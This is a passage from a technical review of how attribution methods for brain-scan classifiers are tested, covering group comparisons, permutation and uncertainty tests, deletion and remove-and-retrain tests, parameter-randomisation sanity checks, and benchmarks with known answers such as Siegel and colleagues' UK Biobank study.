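$$\bar s_i^{\,\text{patients}}-\bar s_i^{\,\text{controls}}=w_i\big(\bar x_i^{\,\text{patients}}-\bar x_i^{\,\text{controls}}\big)$$

A region that differs greatly between the groups shows no difference in scores if its weight is zero, perhaps because the model gets the same information from a neighbouring region. A suppressor region has a large weight but the same average signal in both groups, so the test misses it as well, even though the model depends on it.

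The plain gradient in this model is $w_i$ for everyone, so a test on gradients could never find a difference. Ellis and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although their neural network was not linear. Gradient scores did not differ significantly between patients and controls for any of 28 pairs of brain networks, while LRP scores from the same neural network differed for two pairs.

In a nonlinear model, scores can also differ between groups where average brain measurements do not. *NormMoX* (Masrur and Deligianni, 2026) classified 1,035 people from the ABIDE autism collection by how far their brain measurements deviated from those expected for their age and sex. The network received both the size and the direction of each structural deviation, so unusually thick and unusually thin cortex could both count as evidence of autism. Many of the structural deviations differed in direction between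 people and cancelled out in group averages, but still contributed to the predictions.

Comparing region scores between patients and controls also risks retesting the classifier's accuracy. If scores add up to the output for "patient", and patients get higher outputs than controls, then at least one region must have a higher average score in patients. Böhle and colleagues used LRP to explain the Alzheimer's output for everyone, including controls, and relevance was consistently higher in patients across the regions they plotted. Some of this difference arises because the classifier works. Rescaling each person's scores removes the difference in totals, but can create a false decrease like the one described for the motor cortex.

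Ellis and colleagues tested averages from ten random splits of the data as if the splits were independent. But each training set contained about 80% of the participants, so any two sets shared most of their participants. Masrur and Deligianni correct for such overlap when comparing their models' accuracy. The same correction would make the standard errors in Ellis and colleagues' tests about 1.5 times larger.

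A permutation test with retraining accounts for more of the process. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses and repeat the whole procedure, from feature selection to region scores, perhaps 1,000 times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs give a region at least as high a score as the real run, its p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The shuffled runs use the same atlas, the same rules for combining scores and an equally flexible model, so a region that scores highly only because it is large or noisy will score highly in them too.

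With 1,000 shuffles of the diagnoses, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too high to survive a Bonferroni correction for 116 regions, where the threshold is about 0.0004. Researchers can instead put the regions on a common scale, record the highest score of any region in each shuffled run, and compare the real scores with those maxima. Shuffling within each hospital preserves differences between scanners, but it removes all other associations with diagnosis, including any with head motion, so a region can pass the test because patients moved more.

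Tang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both retrained their classifiers on 1,000 label shuffles, but only to test accuracy. Masrur and Deligianni examined the attribution scores after shuffling labels within sites, and found that 6 to 7% of the attribution to functional measurements remained, and less than 0.02% of the attribution to structural ones. This is reassuring about the scores as a whole, but they ran the check on only two folds, far too few to give each region a p-value. In addition, a model that learns nothing from shuffled labels will have small scores everywhere.

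### Uncertainty in one person's scores

A person's region scores usually come from one scan and one trained network, with no margin of error. Monte Carlo dropout is a common way to estimate that margin. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and passes the same scan through the network many times, producing a range of outputs and of scores for each region.

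Ellis and colleagues tried this, along with a gentler alternative, Monte Carlo batch normalisation, which recalculates the network's internal scaling from random batches of training scans. Group-average scores hardly changed under either method. For individuals, however, the ordinary score often differed significantly from the mean of the repeated runs, especially for gradients. The researchers conclude that clinics reporting this kind of confidence estimate should also average the explanations over the repeated runs.

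Those significant differences may be small. The test compares one number with the mean of many runs, so it becomes more sensitive as the number of runs grows. Before correction for multiple tests, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is enough for significance with 100 runs, and 0.06 with 1,000 runs. The spread of a region's scores, or how often its rank changes, would be more useful to a clinician than the share of people with a significant difference.

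With dropout, some runs also gave no usable scores for any connection. This happened in up to about 10% of runs in most folds, and in some folds the share reached about 50% for LRP. The researchers suspect that dropout had switched off so many units that no path remained from the output back to the input. Batch normalisation almost never caused this problem.

Both methods make random changes to a single trained network, so they omit the effect of retraining it from a different starting point. They also omit variation between two scans of the same person. Researchers could estimate both by scoring each half of a scan separately with several independently trained networks. If the thalamus ranks first in one half and fortieth in the other, its rank is weak evidence about that person.

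### From the group to one patient

A group average describes how much a region contributed, on average, to one model's outputs for a set of people. A precise average can still be wrong about many of them. Suppose a region's scores in 48 patients have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is clearly different from zero (p ≈ 0.001), but if the scores are normally distributed, the region pushes the output towards "control" in 31% of patients. Adding patients would make the average more precise without changing that percentage.

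Böhle and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people to whom their network gave more than a 90% probability of Alzheimer's disease. The highest relevance was mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, for one person, and mainly in frontal areas and the superior temporal gyrus for the other. The researchers chose this pair because the two maps differed most, so the contrast is not typical, but the average map would have explained at least one of them poorly.

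Masrur and Deligianni found that the type of scan showing evidence of autism varied between people. They flagged a person when the evidence from either the functional or the structural scan was stronger than in about 95% of controls. This flagged 28.9% of autistic people and 9.4% of controls, so most autistic participants had no flag. Only about 4% of autistic people had strong evidence in both scans. A group map that combines the two therefore shows a pattern that few individuals have.

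Averaging can also conceal subtypes. If half of the patients have an abnormal thalamus and the other half an abnormal cerebellum, the group map will show both regions at half strength, as if every patient had two mild abnormalities. One remedy is to group people by their scores before averaging. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes this approach and applies it to kidney disease and other medical data. Unlike grouping people by their raw measurements, it gives little weight to differences that are irrelevant to the prediction.

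In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) tested whether clustering people by their Shapley values recovers known subgroups. They merged several subgroups into one class and trained a classifier without the subgroup labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, recovery of tumour subgroups rose from 0.10 with the original gene measurements to 0.68 with Shapley values. For brain scans, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.15.

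The subgroups in the brain data were quarters of the age range, with the youngest and oldest people merged into one class. Ageing has large effects on brain structure, and the UK Biobank sample had about 10,000 people, so subtypes of a psychiatric disorder would probably be harder to recover from a few hundred scans. Clustering software also divides people into groups even when their scores vary smoothly, and the groups may correspond to scanners or stages of illness. Researchers would need to find the same groups in new patients and show that they differ in symptoms, course or response to treatment before calling them subtypes.

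## Testing faithfulness by removing regions or scrambling the model

Researchers can check region scores by experimenting on the classifier, even if nobody knows which regions the disorder affects. They can remove high-scoring regions and see whether its output changes, or scramble the classifier and see whether the scores change. Chan and colleagues found that most researchers in psychiatric imaging instead compare their top regions with earlier literature.

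Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. To turn this into a test, let $x_{\setminus S}$ be a scan in which something uninformative replaces the signals of a set of regions $S$. The effect of that set is

$$\Delta(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

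Region scores are faithful to the extent that sets with higher scores have larger effects. Each test checks only some of the possible sets.

This definition leaves open what should replace a region, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

In a deletion test, researchers replace the highest-scoring region, then the two highest, and so on, and record the output for the original diagnosis each time. An insertion test starts with an empty scan and restores regions in the same order. With $k$ regions replaced or restored, the outputs are

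$$D(k)=f(x\text{ without the top }k),\qquad I(k)=f(x\text{ with only the top }k)$$

If the scores are faithful, $D$ should fall quickly and $I$ should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion, and compare that area with the one for a random ordering of the regions.

The fidelity measures common in work on graph neural networks are single points on these curves, averaged over people:

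$$\text{Fidelity}^+=f(x)-D(k),\qquad \text{Fidelity}^-=f(x)-I(k)$$

A high Fidelity⁺ means the model needs the top regions, and a Fidelity⁻ near zero means they are enough by themselves. Both depend on $k$. If an explanation keeps 110 of 116 regions, its Fidelity⁻ will probably be near zero however it ranks them, so researchers should compare methods at the same $k$.

Scores ranked by absolute value can fail these tests even when they correctly show which regions matter. Suppose the two top-ranked regions have opposite effects, one adding 2 to the log-odds of "patient" and the other subtracting 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

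A deletion test of Matsubara's contribution weights has to replace a region's signal, because the weights would pass trivially if researchers only deleted the region's term from the log-odds.

### Redundant regions

Because occlusion misses regions that can replace each other, it may rank a minor region above them. Suppose a classifier's probability of "patient" is

$$f=0.5+0.4\max(L,R)+0.05\,C$$

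where $L$ and $R$ are signals from the left and right thalamus and $C$ is a signal from the cerebellum. Each is 1 in this patient and 0 once removed.

| Regions removed | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| Left thalamus | 0.95 | 0 |
| Right thalamus | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cerebellum | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Left and right thalamus | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Single removals rank the cerebellum first, although the two thalami together have eight times its effect.

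A full deletion curve can expose the error. If researchers remove both thalami and then the cerebellum, the outputs are 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.74. If they start with the cerebellum, as single removals suggest, they get a worse mean of 0.81. But a researcher who looked only at the first removal would still prefer the wrong order.

In an autism study described in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, researchers blanked out one atlas region at a time in every image and measured how well the network's outputs still separated autistic people from controls. They measured this separation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is larger when two distributions overlap less. They counted a region as important if removing it significantly reduced the divergence. This method uses more information than the drop in accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured,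 but it still misses any region whose information the network can get elsewhere.

With 116 regions, researchers can afford to remove every pair, which takes 6,670 tests per person. For regions $i$ and $j$, they can then calculate

$$\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$$

A positive value means that the regions can replace each other, as the thalami do here (0.40). Triples would take 253,460 tests, and larger groups quickly become impractical. Removing whole clusters of regions with similar signals is then easier, though a cluster's effect doesn't show which of its members the model uses.

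### Scans unlike any the model has seen

Deletion tests assume that the output changes because information was removed, but it may instead change because the altered scan is unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be in a network that classified ordinary photographs with 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour reduced accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, and the original network could not use it.

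Poolpol and colleagues examined how the choice of replacement affects a deletion test on medical scans. Their network classified breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant" with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. They replaced parts of each scan with extreme black, extreme white or the scan's minimum brightness. They also tried attention masking, which makes the network skip those parts. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for three attribution methods and a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

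| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Minimum brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches were covered with extreme black, none of the three methods clearly beat a random order. The black patches were far darker than anything in the test scans and disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, all three methods easily beat the random order. A researcher who tested only black patches might have concluded that the maps were worthless.

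Poolpol and colleagues also say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures support this less well. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but the differences between them are well within the margins of error, and both lead under every replacement. The replacement mainly changes how much the methods differ from chance.

The choice between deletion and insertion mattered more for some methods. With attention masking, Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients, had a deletion area of 0.412, compared with 0.512 for a random order. Its insertion area was 0.525, compared with 0.505 for a random order, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the parts Grad-SAM ranked highest impaired the network's predictions, but those parts were not enough to restore the prediction.

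Poolpol and colleagues also found that a method has an advantage if it explains a particular class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's absolute maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to chance. Attention maps are not class-specific, so comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM partly tests the effect of explaining a particular class. Comparing signed gradient scores with attention weights in psychiatric studies would have the same problem.

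For functional scans, a replacement should keep a region's signal realistic while removing its relation to the other regions. Researchers could shift the region's time series by about a minute, moving the end of the series to the beginning. This leaves the signal's mean, variance and typical rhythm almost unchanged but breaks most of its correlations with other regions. Because the rhythm is preserved, the test would not detect whether a model relies on it. Replacing the signal with one from the same region in another person would be better for such a model.

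### Removing regions and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers score every input in each training and test example, then replace the highest-scoring fraction with a constant. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal.

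Hooker and colleagues ran this test on three large collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

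Integrated Gradients also performed poorly in smaller studies of photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result and notes that the method's completeness did not prevent it.

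However, ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. Suppose a classifier uses only the left thalamus, and the right thalamus always carries the same signal. The accuracies below are invented.

| Regions removed | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Left thalamus | 50% | 70% |
| Right thalamus | 70% | 70% |
| Left and right thalamus | 50% | 50% |

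Suppose the left and right thalamus carry the same diagnostic information, but a classifier uses only the left. A faithful method gives the left thalamus a high score and the right a score of zero. ROAR rates this ranking poorly because, after the left thalamus is removed, the retrained classifier uses the right one instead. A method that gives both thalami high scores does better, even though the original classifier ignores the right. ROAR therefore measures whether the top regions contain information that is missing from the rest of the scan, and is weaker evidence of whether the original classifier used that information.

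Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that inputs can be redundant. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. They also suggest removing inputs in stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last of a redundant group has been removed.

Their own demonstration of why retraining is necessary contains a further complication. They generated artificial data with 16 features:

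$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\text{ if }z>0$$

Only four entries of $\mathbf a$ are nonzero, so four features carry the signal $z$ that determines the label. All 16 share the noise $\eta$. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the order the worst possible ranking would give. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

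The 12 features are suppressors. They measure the shared noise, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore depended on them, and the early fall in the deletion test correctly reflects this, although Hooker and colleagues take it as evidence that tests without retraining mislead. ROAR misses this dependence because a retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. In this example, ROAR gives the wrong answer for a researcher who wants to know which regions a particular classifier uses.

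*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps, as does ROAD, a related test designed to use more realistic replacements. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, for example, one of the paper's methods scored slightly below Grad-CAM, and smoothing its maps brought it level. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out whole neighbourhoods, so less redundant information survives. With brain regions, an equivalent bias would favour a method that spreads credit over regions with similar signals.

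The positions of the removed inputs can reveal the diagnosis. If a method removes the thalamus from patients and the cerebellum from controls, a retrained classifier can distinguish the groups by which region is blank. Researchers can avoid this by removing the same regions from everyone. The replacement value then doesn't matter either, because a feature that is the same for everyone can't help distinguish patients from controls. However, this tests only the group ranking of regions, not the scores of individuals.

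### Keeping only the top-scoring data

Retain-and-retrain (RAR) reverses the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring data and discarding the rest. In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) applied it to schizophrenia (311 people), autism (569) and Alzheimer's disease (372). These counts include controls. They first trained a deep network on the time series of brain components, which are networks of voxels that an algorithm finds in the scans rather than regions from an atlas. They then used Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to score every component at every time point of each scan.

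They then kept the top 5% of the values in each person's scan, calculated the correlations between components from those values alone, and trained a support vector machine on the correlations. For all three disorders, this classifier separated patients from controls significantly better than one trained on a random 5% of the values. This held even when the deep network had been trained on only 15 people per group.

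Using a second, much simpler classifier is a strength because it suggests that the top-scoring data contain a usable difference between the groups, not merely a pattern that one network responds to. But the comparison with random data has two weaknesses.

The correlation between two components can be computed only from frames in which both have a value. If the random 5% consisted of values scattered independently over components and frames, two given components would both keep their value in only 0.25% of frames, which is less than one frame on average in a 160-frame scan. Almost no connectivity would remain to classify. Top-scoring values that cluster in the same frames or components would preserve far more connectivity, even if they were no more informative about the disorder. Rahman and colleagues attribute the better results from larger random samples to better estimates of connectivity.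 A fairer control would move each person's pattern of kept values to a different part of the scan, which would preserve its clustering.

The positions of the kept values may also predict the diagnosis. In the schizophrenia and Alzheimer's data, the top-scoring values were bunched in time in patients and spread more evenly in controls. Correlations between bunched values will differ from those between spread-out ones, whatever the underlying signals. The support vector machine could then learn to recognise how the deep network assigns scores, including any effect of the diagnoses the network was trained on. In autism, the timing did not differ noticeably between the groups, so this objection applies less to that result. Training a classifier on the positions alone would measure how well they predict diagnosis.

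RAR also seems to be a weak way to compare attribution methods. Hooker and colleagues tested the same idea on photographs, as keep-and-retrain, and found that all the methods performed similarly. When information is redundant, many subsets of the data are good enough.

### A benchmark for autism classifiers

Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of attribution methods on psychiatric scans, in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*. They used resting-state scans of 408 autistic people and 476 controls from the ABIDE collection, and kept 1,000 of each person's 6,670 correlations between AAL regions. A small neural network compressed these to 500 numbers, then to 100, and classified people with 98.2% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

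The researchers then ran ROAR on seven attribution methods. They set between 1% and 99% of the top-ranked correlations to zero and retrained the network each time. Accuracy fell most steeply for Integrated Gradients, closely followed by DeepLIFT and two methods that combine gradients with Shapley values. For LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an input, accuracy fell hardly more than it did when correlations were removed at random. Vidya and colleagues conclude that gradient methods suit functional connectivity and that methods based on altering the input do not.

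An accuracy of 98.2% means about 16 mistakes in 884 people, which is far better than most results on the same collection. *Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder* used a similar network, with two hidden layers and autoencoder pretraining, but gave it all the correlations. That network reached 74.82% accuracy, and the paper cites earlier results of 70% to 75%. Vidya and colleagues themselves note that deep networks trained on the full list of correlations have reached at most 66.8%.

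The most likely explanation is the selection of the 1,000 correlations. The researchers used recursive feature elimination, which trains a support vector machine on the diagnoses, drops the least useful features and repeats. They describe this step before the cross-validation and never say that they repeated it within each fold. If they ran it once on all 884 people, the test subjects' diagnoses influenced which features were selected.

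Leakage of this kind can produce very high accuracy from random data. In a hypothetical sample of 884 people split into two equal groups, each person has 6,670 independent random numbers. The 1,000 numbers that differ most between the groups in the full sample are kept, and a classifier then weights each one by its group difference in the training folds. By a rough calculation, cross-validation would give an accuracy of about 93%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Real correlations are not independent of each other, which should reduce the effect, but recursive elimination chooses features that work well together, which should increase it.

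The same calculation gives about 90% for 1,112 people, the size of the collection before the researchers excluded those who had moved too much. Their classifier's accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2% after that exclusion. They attribute the rise to cleaner data, but leaky selection would also make accuracy rise as the sample shrank, because chance differences are larger in smaller samples.

Other results support this. In a table in *A network clustering based feature selection strategy for classifying autism spectrum disorder*, a linear support vector machine has an accuracy of about 52% on whole-brain features and about 97% with recursive feature elimination. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced this leak in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They predicted attention problems from resting connectivity in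 several hundred young people. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01 with correct feature selection and 0.48 when they selected features on the training and test data together.

The leak also changed the models' weights. Across four datasets, the median correlation between the weights of the leaky and correct models ranged from 0.39 to 0.72, lower than for any other kind of leak that Rosenblatt and colleagues tried. An explanation of a leaky model can therefore highlight different connections from an explanation of a correct one.

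The ROAR ranking would still have some meaning if there was leakage, because Integrated Gradients may still have been the best method at finding the correlations that separated the groups in these 884 people. But if many of those correlations differed only by chance, the methods were tested on an unusually easy problem, in which a nearly linear model could add up hundreds of weak differences. The methods could rank differently with a classifier that is 70% accurate and relies on fewer, overlapping connections. Vidya and colleagues also say that LIME did well in the original ROAR study, but that study, by Hooker and colleagues, did not test LIME.

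ROAR did not test the published list of brain regions, because it removed connections in order of their own scores. *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers scored each region by multiplying the number of times it appeared among the top connections by its highest weight. The calcarine sulcus, in the primary visual cortex, came first under all three ways of preparing the scans. To test the region list, the researchers would have had to remove all of a region's connections at once, repeat the feature selection inside each fold, and retrain.

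### Randomising the model's parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the model instead of the scan. A trained network's parameters contain everything it has learned, so if replacing them with random numbers barely changes the scores, the scores cannot reveal what the network learned.

Researchers either randomise the layers cumulatively until the whole network is random, or randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. After each change, they recalculate the scores and measure how similar they are to the originals, for instance with a rank correlation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods that failed the test.

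The test assumes that any remaining similarity comes from the attribution method. It can also come from the scan. Suppose a region's score is $|w_i x_i|$, where $w_i$ is a weight and $x_i$ the region's signal. A region with a strong signal will tend to have a high score whatever its weight. If the weights of the trained and random networks are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the logarithms of their scores is

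$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log|x|)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log|x|)+\operatorname{Var}(\log|w|)}$$

where the variances are taken across regions. If signals and weights vary equally, $\rho$ is 0.5, even though the two networks have nothing in common. Adding up voxel scores has a similar effect, because sums favour large regions in both networks.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of parameter randomisation also depend on the task and its data. When a picture contains a single object, both a trained and a random network may produce maps that highlight it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, of which only one determines the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. The test can therefore make a method look worse than it is, and guided backpropagation's earlier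 failure may have been partly due to the pictures used.

The scrambling test can also make a method look more faithful than it is. A program that used the network's parameters only to seed a random number generator, then assigned region scores at random, would pass easily because its scores would change completely whenever the parameters did. Passing the test rules out only one way of being unfaithful, which is ignoring the parameters, so researchers still need to test the scores by removing regions.

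### Randomising the labels

In Adebayo and colleagues' other test, researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the training subjects, train a new network until it fits the shuffled diagnoses, and compare its attribution scores with the original network's on the same scans. The new network can only have memorised the training subjects, so scores that depend on the link between scans and diagnoses should differ between the two networks.

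This test uses the same shuffling as a permutation test, but it checks whether the attribution scores depend on what the network was trained on.

The test assumes that the original network learned something other than noise. In a small psychiatric sample, it may also have memorised many of its training subjects. Even two networks trained on the correct diagnoses can then produce quite different scores, so a difference between the original network and networks trained on shuffled diagnoses proves little. Researchers also need to know how well region scores agree between networks trained on the correct diagnoses from different random starts. If the average rank correlation between those networks is 0.50, and their correlation with the shuffled networks is 0.45, the diagnoses have barely influenced the ranking. If the correlation with the shuffled networks is 0.05, the diagnoses have influenced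 it strongly.

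## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

Removal and scrambling tests check whether region scores match a classifier's behaviour. Researchers can also train a network on a task that depends on regions they have chosen, then see whether an attribution method finds those regions. They have to construct this task because nobody knows exactly which regions any given psychiatric disorder affects.

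### Ways to construct a known answer

One way to test an attribution method is to insert artificial lesions into real scans and train a network to detect them. The correct regions are then known exactly, but the network may learn to spot unnatural edges instead of anything about brains. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, use unaltered scans and train the network to predict something tied to a known region. If the network has to predict the volume of the hippocampus, the attribution method should highlight the hippocampus. This assumes that the rest of the brain doesn't help with the prediction.

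Simulations offer more control. A computer model of the brain generates the scans, and researchers alter chosen regions in the simulated patients. The results apply to real patients only if the simulated signals resemble real ones and the disorder resembles the alteration.

A third approach uses tasks that earlier research has linked to particular regions, such as moving a hand or looking at faces. This standard is looser because a neural network may need only some of those regions.

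All three approaches assume that the network learned the intended signal. If it learned a shortcut instead, an accurate map of its behaviour will appear wrong.

### Predicting one brain measurement

Siegel and colleagues used structural scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a 3D ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, for each prediction task. In each of the simplest tasks, the network predicted one of ten measurements, such as the brightness of the putamen, the volume of the caudate or the thickness of a patch of cortex.

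Raw measurements would not have worked. Ageing shrinks the hippocampus and enlarges the ventricles, so a network could estimate the size of one from the other. The researchers therefore removed whatever each measurement shared with the rest of the brain. They summarised the other regions' measurements as principal components, which are weighted sums that capture the main ways in which the measurements vary together. If $y$ is the original measurement and $c_1,\dots,c_M$ are the components, the corrected target is

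$$\tilde y=y-\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m c_m\Big)$$

where linear regression supplies the coefficients $\beta$. The researchers chose $M$ by looking at maps of how strongly each voxel correlated with the corrected target. It ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, at the base of the frontal lobe.

They then blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks. For nine of the ten targets, $R^2$, the share of variance the network explains, fell to between 0 and 0.04. For pallidum brightness, for instance, it fell from 0.74 to 0. For the tenth target, brain stem volume, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

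This check shows that the rest of the brain is not enough to predict the target, but the rest of the brain could still be relevant. Suppose the volume of the hippocampus is $h=g+\ell$, where $g$ depends on overall brain size and $\ell$ is the local part. The two are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The corrected target is $\ell$.

| What the network can see | Best possible $R^2$ for $\ell$ |
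|---|---|
| Everything except the hippocampus | 0 |
| Only the hippocampus | 0.5 |
| The whole brain | 1 |

The best network measures $g$ elsewhere in the brain and subtracts it from $h$. The rest of the brain is then a suppressor, so a faithful method should give it some credit. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but argue that biomedical explanations should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable for a biologist, but it is a different criterion from faithfulness. Training a network on the target region alone would show how much the rest of the brain contributes.

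### How the methods scored

Siegel and colleagues used three measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the target region:

$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\text{score inside the target region}}{\text{total score}}$$

The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the target is among the three highest-scoring regions. There are between 101 and 191 regions, depending on whether the two sides of the brain count separately, so a random ranking would have a true positive rate of 2 to 3%. The false positive rate is the share of scans with high scores more than 20 millimetres from the target. The table covers eight of the ten targets. Grad-CAM used the network's last convolutional layer, as is usual, and the LRP ranges include results from four sets of propagation rules.

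| Target | SmoothGrad, true positives | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, false positives | LRP, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 99% | 71% | 1% | 11–45% |
| Putamen, brightness | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Caudate, volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
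| Orbital gyrus, area | 99% | 68% | 5% | 23–35% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 99% | 61% | 2% | 8–22% |

SmoothGrad almost always found the target. Siegel and colleagues also consider DeepLIFT and gradient times input reliable, but recommend SmoothGrad because it doesn't need a baseline. The pattern was similar when they repeated the main analysis with a different network architecture, DenseNet-121.

Finer maps did not improve Grad-CAM's performance, although the coarseness of its maps seemed a likely cause of its failures. Averaged over the eight targets, its true positive rate fell from 38% with the last layer to 23%, 14% and 2.5% with progressively earlier, more detailed layers. The earlier layers apparently lack meaningful features despite their higher resolution.

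LRP's false positives are unlikely to be suppressors that it correctly identified. The researchers removed the most components from the area of the gyrus rectus, so suppressors should matter a lot there, but LRP had its lowest false positive rates on that target.

The propagation rules are a better explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that under some LRP rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. Two of the four rule sets that Siegel and colleagues tested rely on the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions. Suppose a unit $a$ adds the signals of the putamen and the ventricles, a unit $b$ carries the ventricles' signal alone, and the next unit outputs $a-b$. If both signals are 1, then $a=2$, $b=1$ and the output is 1. The ventricles have no effect, because their signal cancels. The z⁺ rule sends all the relevance to $a$, which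 splits it equally between the two regions, so the ventricles get 0.5. The basic LRP rule gives $a$ a relevance of 2 and $b$ a relevance of −1, so the ventricles get 1 − 1 = 0.

This fits the good results for gradient times input, which is equivalent to using the basic rule throughout. Siegel and colleagues therefore blame the rule sets rather than LRP as a whole. They also suspect that very bright or dark voxels attract too much relevance. Their figures give this some support, since two rule sets that used a "flat" rule in the first layer, which ignores voxel brightness, had lower false positive rates than their counterparts on all eight targets.

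### Artificial diseases, lesions and brain age

The next tasks spread the signal over several regions. To create two "artificial diseases", Siegel and colleagues labelled people as patients if one corrected measurement was above the 60th percentile and another was at or below the 40th. They left out anyone near the middle on either measurement. One disease combined a large gyrus rectus with a small caudate, and the other combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus.

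The networks were 83% and 80% accurate, but always answering "control" would have been about 75% accurate because about three quarters of the people were controls. The scoring was also lenient because the researchers merged the two regions into one target. A map that highlighted only the caudate, and none of the gyrus rectus, could still have a perfect relevance mass accuracy.

For a more realistic task, they trained a network to predict the total volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age and are associated with stroke and dementia. Its predictions explained 93% of the variance. They then compared the attribution maps with each person's own spots, as outlined by a separate program. SmoothGrad again located the spots best, though its maps for individuals were less sharp than in the single-region tasks.

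The last task was to predict age. Nobody knows which regions a correct attribution would highlight for this task, so the researchers compared each person's 17 highest-scoring regions with 17 that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad had a high overlap, but the researchers acknowledge that this measures only plausibility.

The choice of attribution method can reverse a finding. Siegel and colleagues applied several methods to a network that predicts age, using scans from 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched controls. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation suggested that the area around the ventricles contributed more to the predictions for patients, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input suggested that it contributed less. The researchers say that both cannot be true, but scores that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient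 can also be small because the network's response has levelled off. This is a less convincing explanation for why LRP and SmoothGrad disagreed, because DeepLIFT is designed to handle levelling off and it agreed with SmoothGrad.

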